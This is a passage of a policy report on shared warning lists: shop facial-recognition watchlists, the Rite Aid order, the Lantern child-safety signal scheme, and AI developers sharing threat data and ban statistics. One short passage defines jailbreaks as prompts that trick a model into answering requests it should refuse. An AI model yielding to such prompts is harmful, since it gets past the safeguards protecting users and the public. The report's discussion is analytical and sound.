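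The ICO warned in its letter that it would return to the matter if it heard of further incidents. Shipton reported in February 2026, ten months after staff barred Long, that the ICO had told Long it was seeking information from both B&M and Facewatch. The ICO also has the complaints from Anna and Sinkevych. It could reopen the whole case or treat each complaint as an isolated mistake. Reopening the case would be better, because wrongful entries in different chains suggest a fault in how Facewatch accepts reports.

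Meanwhile, the ICO has encouraged retailers to share more information about suspected offenders. In July 2026 it published *Using personal information to protect your business from crime*, a guide telling small shops that they may warn other businesses about these people, preferably through a local crime reduction partnership with clear rules. The guide sets a "high bar" for facial recognition, since the cameras scan everyone, and asks shops to decide case by case whether a person belongs on a watchlist. In one example, a shopkeeper bars a violent customer and puts a picture behind the counter for her staff, to be reviewed after perhaps three months. Facewatch could keep that customer on its list for two years.

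### Sainsbury's expansion and the evidence on theft

Sainsbury's tried Facewatch in two stores, Sydenham and Bath Oldfield Park, and had it in 55 by July 2026. It planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). Shops have good reasons to want it. The British Retail Consortium counts about 43,000 violent incidents against staff a year on top of the thefts, and a cashier who knows a violent customer has just walked in can stay away or call for help.

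Sainsbury's says that theft and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% with the system, IBTimes UK reports. A fall that large probably includes some real effect, but a company's own before-and-after comparison can overstate it. If Sainsbury's started with stores where theft was unusually high, some of it would have fallen anyway. Thieves who avoid one supermarket may also steal from the next, which doesn't benefit shops as a whole. Sainsbury's is adding the system to 150 more stores within a few months, so it could easily get better evidence by choosing at random which of them get the cameras first, then comparing theft in those stores and neighbouring shops with theft in the rest.

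The company also says 90% of the people the system identifies don't come back, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). This is a poor measure of success for a list that may contain errors. Long hasn't returned to B&M either, so he would be counted as a deterred thief in a statistic like this.

The law proposed so far wouldn't change much for shoppers because it concerns police use. The government has consulted on a legal framework for police facial recognition, and the ICO has asked for stricter tests of proportionality and better protection against bias, according to MLex's *UK police facial-recognition use needs tighter rules, privacy watchdog says* (2026). If Facewatch starts to alert the police directly, officers could respond to a flag based on a private company's reading of a shop assistant's statement, and rules written for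 the police's own watchlists might not cover how the company decided to flag that person.

### The American order against Rite Aid

The FTC went much further than the ICO in a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the FTC, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it believed had stolen or caused trouble. Only Rite Aid's own stores used the list, but an entry made in one state could set off an alert in another. The FTC relied on its general power to stop unfair business practices, not on the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

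According to the FTC, Rite Aid collected tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and even news stories. It never asked its two suppliers how accurate the technology was, and it didn't track false alerts, of which there were thousands. The system sometimes matched customers with people listed for incidents thousands of miles away, and it flagged the same person in dozens of stores across the country. Head office could have seen from the data that something was wrong. False alerts were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group than in mostly white areas. Staff followed customers, searched them, threw them out and called the police, and the company discouraged staff from telling anyone about the system.

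Rite Aid settled in December 2023, and a federal judge approved the order on 26 February 2024 (FTC). The order banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the images and any algorithms it had developed from them. It also had to assess the risks of any automated biometric security system it used in future, and stop using the system if it couldn't control them. The order did not compensate the people whom staff had wrongly accused.

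The order also gave shoppers rights that Facewatch doesn't offer. Rite Aid would have to tell people when it put their biometric data on a list, tell them again when it acted against them because of an alert, and investigate complaints and answer them in writing. Indge would have left the shop knowing what staff thought she had done if she had received the second notice. The first would have helped Long more, because he would have learned of the accusation while the footage was recent and before anyone called him a thief in front of other customers.

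Shops have more difficulty than banks telling people they are listed, because a shop may know only a face. But Home Bargains staff accused Anna in person, and could have handed her a card with the accusation, the name of the list and a way to dispute it. If a shop picks someone out from a recording afterwards, the first practical chance to give them a card may be their next visit, when it would at least replace the QR code in the window. Rite Aid's experience won't show how well such notices work, because the company closed its last stores in 2025, while the ban was still running.

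## User warnings shared between online platforms and AI developers

A shop can hand a suspected thief a card in person, but an online platform closes accounts remotely, and the owner may never learn that another company's warning prompted the closure.

Lantern is one of the better documented schemes for sharing such warnings. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies that works against online child sexual abuse, launched it in 2023. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions belonged to it by the end of 2025. Members share "signals", pieces of information that may help another company find abuse on its own service.

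| Type of signal | Shared in 2025 | Deleted in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 18,243 |
| Hashes (digital fingerprints of known images or files) | 369,230 | 24,905 |
| Keywords and prompts for generative AI | 32,729 | 609 |
| Account information | 6,941 | 453 |
| Total | 983,602 | 44,210 |

Only the account signals, 0.7% of the total, directly flag a person. But a company that finds a listed link or image in someone's messages will also look at the sender. Members took action against about 31,500 accounts in 2025, more than four for every account signal shared that year. Many of these actions therefore probably began with a link or file, or with an investigation that spread beyond the first account.

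### The case for Lantern

An adult may meet a child in an online game and then ask the child to move the conversation to a private messaging service. Each company sees only what happens on its own service. If the game company bans the adult, the contact can continue on the messaging service.

In one case, Twitch, a live-streaming site, shared signals about activity it had already reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. The signals led Meta to the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be exploiting children. Meta's investigation suggested that he was head coach at a children's football academy in Britain. Meta passed on its findings, and British police arrested him. He was on bail and under investigation when the Tech Coalition published its report.

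Twitch's own report might eventually have led police to the same man, so the case doesn't prove that the arrest depended on Lantern. But faster identification of a suspect who works with children is a large benefit, and few other shared risk lists have a comparable known benefit.

The yearly totals are poor evidence of how much abuse Lantern prevents. Members reported action against 102,082 accounts in 2024, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, and against less than a third as many in 2025. The Tech Coalition explains that members report results voluntarily and that yearly changes reflect how they record them, so the fall doesn't show that Lantern became less useful.

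### What a member must do before banning someone

A member of Lantern must review a signal by hand before uploading it, and label it with at least one tag from a shared vocabulary. The signal must concern a breach of the member's own rules against child sexual abuse, and sharing it must be necessary and proportionate. Members that receive the signal must investigate for themselves, and may act only if they find a breach of their own rules. Lantern has no function for banning people automatically.

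These separate reviews could prevent most of the damage from a wrong signal. Suppose a member shares a signal about an innocent person, and ten other members each find a matching account. If each company's reviewers catch the mistake nine times out of ten, an average of one company would ban the person, compared with all ten if they copied the first company's decision. Even with separate reviews, the chance of at least one wrongful ban among the ten is 65% (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>).

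That calculation assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because they all see the same accusation before they open the account. Still, they are better placed than shop staff with a Facewatch alert, who can compare only a face. A platform can check whether anything in the account's history supports the warning.

Before Lantern's launch, the Tech Coalition commissioned an assessment of these risks from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights. The *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) found that most members checked signals by hand, but warned that others might act on them without checking because they lacked staff or feared legal trouble if they ignored one. It also warned that members might punish users for conduct on other platforms without verifying it.

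In 2025, 30 of the 31 members completed the year's training and compliance review, and the other had joined too late to do so. The yearly review may detect a company with no procedure, but it is less likely to detect a tired reviewer who approves everything.

Automation could add to the pressure on reviewers. In 2025, five members connected their own software to Lantern's database, and 22 used it through a web page. The Tech Coalition wants more of them to connect directly, which would speed up matching signals with accounts. Unless members also hire more reviewers, each reviewer will have less time per match.

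### Warnings about children

Lantern's rules on children's data have loosened since it began. At first, members could not share information about child or teenage users, apart from hashes of abuse images. BSR advised keeping that rule unless evidence showed that companies needed such data to protect children.

In 2025 the Tech Coalition introduced a procedure for cases in which the main perpetrator is a minor, because its members were detecting more such cases. The contributor must take extra care to verify the accusation and the need to share it. The Tech Coalition then helps limit the warning to the company directly concerned, and a tag marks it as sensitive.

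Sending a warning to one company is much safer than showing it to 30. It is less clear what happens to the warning as the child grows up. The Dutch protocol for fraud registers allows shorter retention periods for very young people, while Lantern's report mentions a retention schedule that members follow but gives no time limits for these warnings or any others.

### How a wrong signal gets removed

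Every member must let users appeal a ban. But as BSR pointed out, a user banned by several members has to appeal to each of them. Winning one appeal doesn't remove the signal, which only the member that uploaded it can delete.

Suppose a chat service misreads a joke and shares the user's email address as a signal in Lantern, and a game and a payment app then close the user's accounts. The user appeals to the game company, which reopens the account. The signal is still in Lantern, so the next member that checks it may start another investigation. The user would do better to appeal to the chat service first, because it can delete the signal, but they would have to work out that the chat service was the source.

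Deleting the signal wouldn't necessarily reopen the payment account either. The 2025 report doesn't describe any duty to notify members that have already acted on a signal when its contributor withdraws it. After a deletion, the Tech Coalition keeps only the date and the type of signal. This protects the person's privacy, but the Tech Coalition can't later trace who received the signal.

It also makes the deletion figures hard to interpret. The 453 account signals that members deleted in 2025 could include signals about innocent people as well as signals that had reached the end of their retention period. BSR had suggested that false signals and signals nobody had acted on expire automatically.

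A false accusation of child abuse can do far more damage than a false accusation of shoplifting. BSR mentions arrest and the loss of a job, which reopening an account can't undo. It considers some people more likely to be falsely accused, including gay and transgender people, whom political campaigns have accused of grooming, and speakers of languages that detection software handles badly.

Grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them, is also harder to define than an illegal image. BSR expected more errors from signals of this kind, which made up about a third of the account signals in 2025 (2,283 of 6,941).

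### What Lantern leaves out of its figures

BSR advised the Tech Coalition to publish how many signals turned out to be unsubstantiated and how many accounts members had wrongly removed. The 2025 report includes neither figure. It also omits the number of appeals and the number of people whom members told about a signal.

The Tech Coalition said in its response to BSR that it had implemented 9 of the 19 recommendations and was pursuing or investigating the other 10. One was to look into independent audits and access for trusted researchers. The explanation printed under that recommendation is about how Twitch users report content and seems to come from a different assessment.

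Members already produce much of the evidence needed to estimate an error rate. They can react to each other's signals, and 21 of them reported results in 2025. The Tech Coalition plans to collect results throughout the year and wants to record cases where a signal matched an account the receiving company had already punished. That would count only the times two companies agreed. To estimate errors, it would also have to count the accounts that reviewers checked because of a signal and found nothing wrong with.

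Members don't have to tell people about a signal. The Tech Coalition checks that their privacy policies explain how they share data, and these explanations resemble the general warning in British bank application forms. Secrecy is easier to justify here than on most lists, because a suspect who learns of an investigation could destroy evidence or threaten a child. As with the bank registers, that reason weakens once the company has closed the account. The company could then tell most people that information from another service contributed to the decision, and delay only when police ask.

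### The AI developers' agreement

AI developers have also begun to share warnings, but no public document describes a shared list of banned users among them.

The documented sharing takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks from the most advanced AI. The members that have tried it out are the four founders (Google through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind), Amazon and Meta. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

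- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering a request it should refuse.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Examples include attack methods and "potential threat actors".
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

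Most of this information is about models, and a jailbreak can be shared without naming the person who wrote it. The second category differs because a "threat actor" is a person or group.

The agreement limits how members may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including safety research and model testing. Another is improving threat detection, which includes "threat actor profiling", solely for safety and security purposes. A profile might combine email addresses, internet addresses and typical behaviour so that a company can recognise the same attacker again. A company that closes its own customers' accounts because they match the profile is using it as a flag.

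Developers watch a small group of people most closely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, describes some of them in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They include suspected state-backed hackers, criminals, spyware sellers and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic gives the groups it tracks its own labels, and says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. It also says these cases aren't typical misuse. Few people would object to companies warning each other about a hacking gang, so most of the risk to ordinary users depends on how far sharing extends beyond such cases.

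### Sharing to stop model copying

By April 2026, the sharing had spread to a commercially valuable subject. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a developer collects large numbers of a model's answers and trains another model on them. The companies consider this a breach of their terms of service and were trying to stop Chinese competitors from doing it.

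It is debatable whether the March 2025 agreement was meant to cover efforts to stop competitors from copying a product. The agreement restricts shared information to safety and security purposes, and preventing copying also protects revenue. Developers can reply that a copy may lack the original's safeguards, which is a safety concern.

An innocent customer could easily be mistaken for someone copying a model. A university laboratory comparing chatbots might use automated accounts to send each one 100,000 questions covering every subject, and a company collecting training data would do much the same. If one developer flagged the laboratory and the others trusted the flag, the researchers would lose access to all the models they were comparing. Asking them what the questions were for would probably clear up the mistake, but nothing the Forum has published requires a member to ask.

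### What the Forum offers people whose data it shares

The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* states that most of the shared information is technical, but that in limited circumstances it may contain personal data, including online identifiers, information about users' prompts and the model's answers, and details such as timestamps. Prompts can be very revealing, but they can also mislead out of context. A novelist's questions about poisons might look alarming to someone who has not seen the chapter they were for.

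People can email the Forum to see, correct or delete their data. It reserves the right to refuse if:

- a request is unreasonable or excessive
- the law forbids disclosure, or disclosure could harm someone else's rights
- deletion would conflict with a legal or business obligation to keep the data
- it can't verify that the data belongs to the person asking.

The last ground may exclude many people, because a shared record might contain only a username or an internet address. The person would have to prove that it was theirs, perhaps after the company had closed the account they needed as proof. Facewatch has the same problem and asks people for a photograph and proof of identity, but the Forum's notice doesn't specify what proof the Forum would accept.

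Under the notice, the Forum keeps data for as long as it needs it for its sharing activities, legal obligations and other legitimate purposes, with no fixed limit. The Forum doesn't promise to pass a correction on to the members that received the data.

People outside the scheme can't tell how often this sharing affects users. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that members have exchanged all three categories of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this has supported their safety work. It doesn't say how many people the information concerned, or whether anyone lost an account because of it. The Forum has published no figures, while Lantern has published incomplete ones.

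### What appeal figures can show

Individual developers publish more. Anthropic's figures don't separate out bans that followed another company's warning, but they show how little appeals can reveal about errors. The earlier rows come from two updates, one covering late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the other covering the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The figures for the second half of 2025 come from Anthropic (2026), and the newest come from a July update (Anthropic, 2026).

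| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned per 10,000 bans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 37 |

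In the second half of 2025, Anthropic overturned about 12 in every 10,000 bans. This rate does not measure how many bans were mistakes, because more than 96% of the banned accounts never appealed. If every banned account had appealed, with the same success rate as those that did, Anthropic would have overturned about 47,000 bans instead of 1,700. For the first half of 2026, the same calculation gives 1.2 million instead of 42,000.

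The higher numbers are probably much too high. Someone who opens thousands of accounts to send spam will replace the banned ones without appealing. If 10 million of the 11.4 million accounts banned in early 2026 belonged to such spammers, and none of them appealed, the other 1.4 million would belong to ordinary users, of whom 28% appealed and 3% got their accounts back.

The lower numbers aren't a firm minimum either. A company may reopen an account as a second chance even when the ban was justified. A reviewer who sees only the evidence that led to a ban may also uphold a wrongful one. MBNA's staff made a similar mistake when they checked Linda Johnson's debt only against their own records.

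The share of successful appeals tripled in 2026. The table is consistent with Anthropic's detection becoming less careful or its reviewers becoming more careful. The mix of bans may also have changed. In August 2025 Anthropic described bans as a response to usage policy breaches, and by January 2026 it also mentioned its rules on where people may use Claude. Someone banned for being in the wrong country isn't accused of harm and may find it easier to prove a mistake.

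Anthropic could estimate the share of its bans that are mistaken at low cost by fully reviewing a random sample of 1,000. If the true share were near 3%, the estimate would be accurate to within about one percentage point. Separate samples for each ban reason would be even more useful.

### When a ban follows the person

Most online bans apply to an account, so a banned user can often open another with a new email address. This helps determined abusers, but it also helps people who were banned by mistake.

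Identity checks could change this. Anthropic's help page on the checks, preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), says they help prevent abuse and enforce the company's policies. A blog post, *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), says that from 8 July 2026 the company would require photo identification and a selfie from users it suspected of abuse or of being too young. Persona, a verification company, runs the checks, which don't apply to corporate customers or to developers who use Claude through its API.

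A company that knows a banned user's name, date of birth and face can recognise them when they open a new account. Neither page mentions Anthropic doing this. But if a developer did, a wrongly banned person would lose access to the whole service instead of one account, and could not return by using another email address. A good appeals process therefore matters much more once a company has checked users' identities.

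Identity checks could also make shared warnings more effective. Usernames and email addresses differ from one service to another, so a warning based on them often matches nobody. A passport number or facial measurements would match the same person everywhere. These identifiers would also reduce false matches between people with similar names, a problem TransUnion caused by ignoring birth dates. But, as with credit files, they wouldn't help a victim of identity theft, such as someone whose passport a criminal had used to pass the check.

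### Reports to the police

Some warnings go to the authorities as well as to other companies. US law requires online services to report any apparent child abuse images they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and protects them from most lawsuits over those reports. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. More than 12,600 came from comparing uploads with hashes of known images, a method that is seldom wrong. Another 2,018 came from software that classifies uncatalogued images, which is more likely to make mistakes.

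Anthropic may also have made it easier for police to get users' conversations. According to the same blog post, it replaced a requirement for a formal legal demand with a "good faith belief" standard, which would let it decide for itself to hand over data. The post is a brief summary, and the effect of the change depends heavily on the exact terms. A company that sees a threat to someone's life can't wait for a court, but a "good faith belief" standard could also cover much less urgent cases.

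An appeal to the company can reopen a user's account, but it can't undo a report to the police, who may still have it. Lantern lets members mark a signal as also reported to the authorities and record the report number. If the member that shared the signal later found that it had accused the wrong person, it could use that number to send a correction to NCMEC, though Lantern's published rules don't require this.

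### European rights to reasons and an appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act gives banned users more protection than American law does. A hosting service (one that stores information at a user's request) must send the user a statement of reasons when it suspends or closes an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must give the facts the service relied on, the rule it says the user broke, and whether software was involved.

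Online platforms, which also make users' content public, have further duties unless they are small companies. They must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and can't leave decisions on them to software alone. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. This costs the user little or nothing, and the platform normally pays the fees if the user wins. The body's decision isn't binding, and the user can still go to court.

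| Service that closes the account | Statement of reasons | Complaint and outside dispute body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public social network | Yes | Yes |
| Private file storage | Yes | No |
| Payment app | Not under this Act | Not under this Act |
| Chatbot, private conversation | Arguable | Probably not |

Chatbots don't fit these categories well. Private conversations with Claude aren't available to the public, so the chatbot as a whole doesn't look like an online platform. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of the Claude.ai service fall under the Act, and describes how the company blocks illegal links found by its search provider. Anthropic relies on specially adapted Claude models to detect banned conduct. A user flagged by one of these models over a private conversation might not be owed reasons under the Act, while someone banned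 over a public post on a social network would be.

The Act is also less useful against a shared flag than it looks. A Lantern member that receives a warning must find a breach of its own rules before it acts, so its statement of reasons can truthfully describe that breach and leave out the warning. This separate review makes a wrongful ban less likely, but it also lets the member withhold the original accusation from the person who would need to challenge it.

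Data protection law may help more. Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for their data and any available information about its source. A company that corrects or deletes data must tell those who received it, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A wrongly banned European could ask the game company for the source, then ask the chat service to delete the warning and notify the others. Companies can limit their answers to protect other people or an investigation, and in child abuse cases they will often have grounds to. The person also has to suspect that a shared warning exists before asking.

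In the United States, courts have generally let platforms close accounts as they see fit, and federal law protects platforms that remove content in good faith. The Fair Credit Reporting Act probably doesn't help someone banned from a chatbot, because a chatbot account isn't credit, a job or a home, although the Act may yet apply to AI profiles of job applicants. A payment app that closes an account because of a shared warning is closer to what the Act covers.

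### The American liability shield and calls for wider sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from lawsuits for sharing or receiving "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet address behind an attack, if they follow its rules. Before sharing one, a company must remove personal information it knows isn't directly related to a threat. Singapore's legal protection for banks is also conditional.

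The Act seems to cover only some of the warnings AI developers might share. A warning about someone trying to steal a model from a company's servers fits its definition of a threat well, but that definition excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. A warning that someone asked a chatbot forbidden questions would probably fall outside it, and so might one about an ordinary customer whose only violation was collecting the model's answers.

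The Act's legal protection is also temporary. It lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November for less than three months, then extended it in early 2026 to 30 September 2026. Information shared while the Act was in force stays protected, but anything shared after that date is protected only if Congress has renewed the Act.

In a May 2026 paper, the Frontier Model Forum argues that firms will stop sharing information if they fear lawsuits, regulatory penalties or a loss of competitive advantage, and it calls for clearer legal protections. It also objects to rules under which voluntary sharing would trigger compulsory incident reports. Both concerns are reasonable when the information is about a flaw in a model. A company that learns of a new jailbreak should be able to tell its competitors the same day without asking a lawyer.

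The argument is weaker for information about people. American credit law gave bureaus and contributors legal protection in exchange for duties such as investigating disputes. The Forum's paper proposes no duties towards the users whose data its members share. Congress could easily give broad protection for sharing technical flaws, but protect sharing identities only if the company corrects its mistakes with every recipient.

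Both schemes are still growing. The Forum plans to try sharing warnings with other AI developers and is exploring doing so with governments. The Tech Coalition is admitting more financial institutions and wants more signals from companies that offer AI products. BSR expected growth to protect children better but also to increase the risk of error, since newer and smaller members may have fewer people to check a warning. Six companies can probably settle a doubtful case by phone, but with 60 members, including governments, a wrongly flagged user would need a correction procedure that doesn't depend on the members knowing each other.
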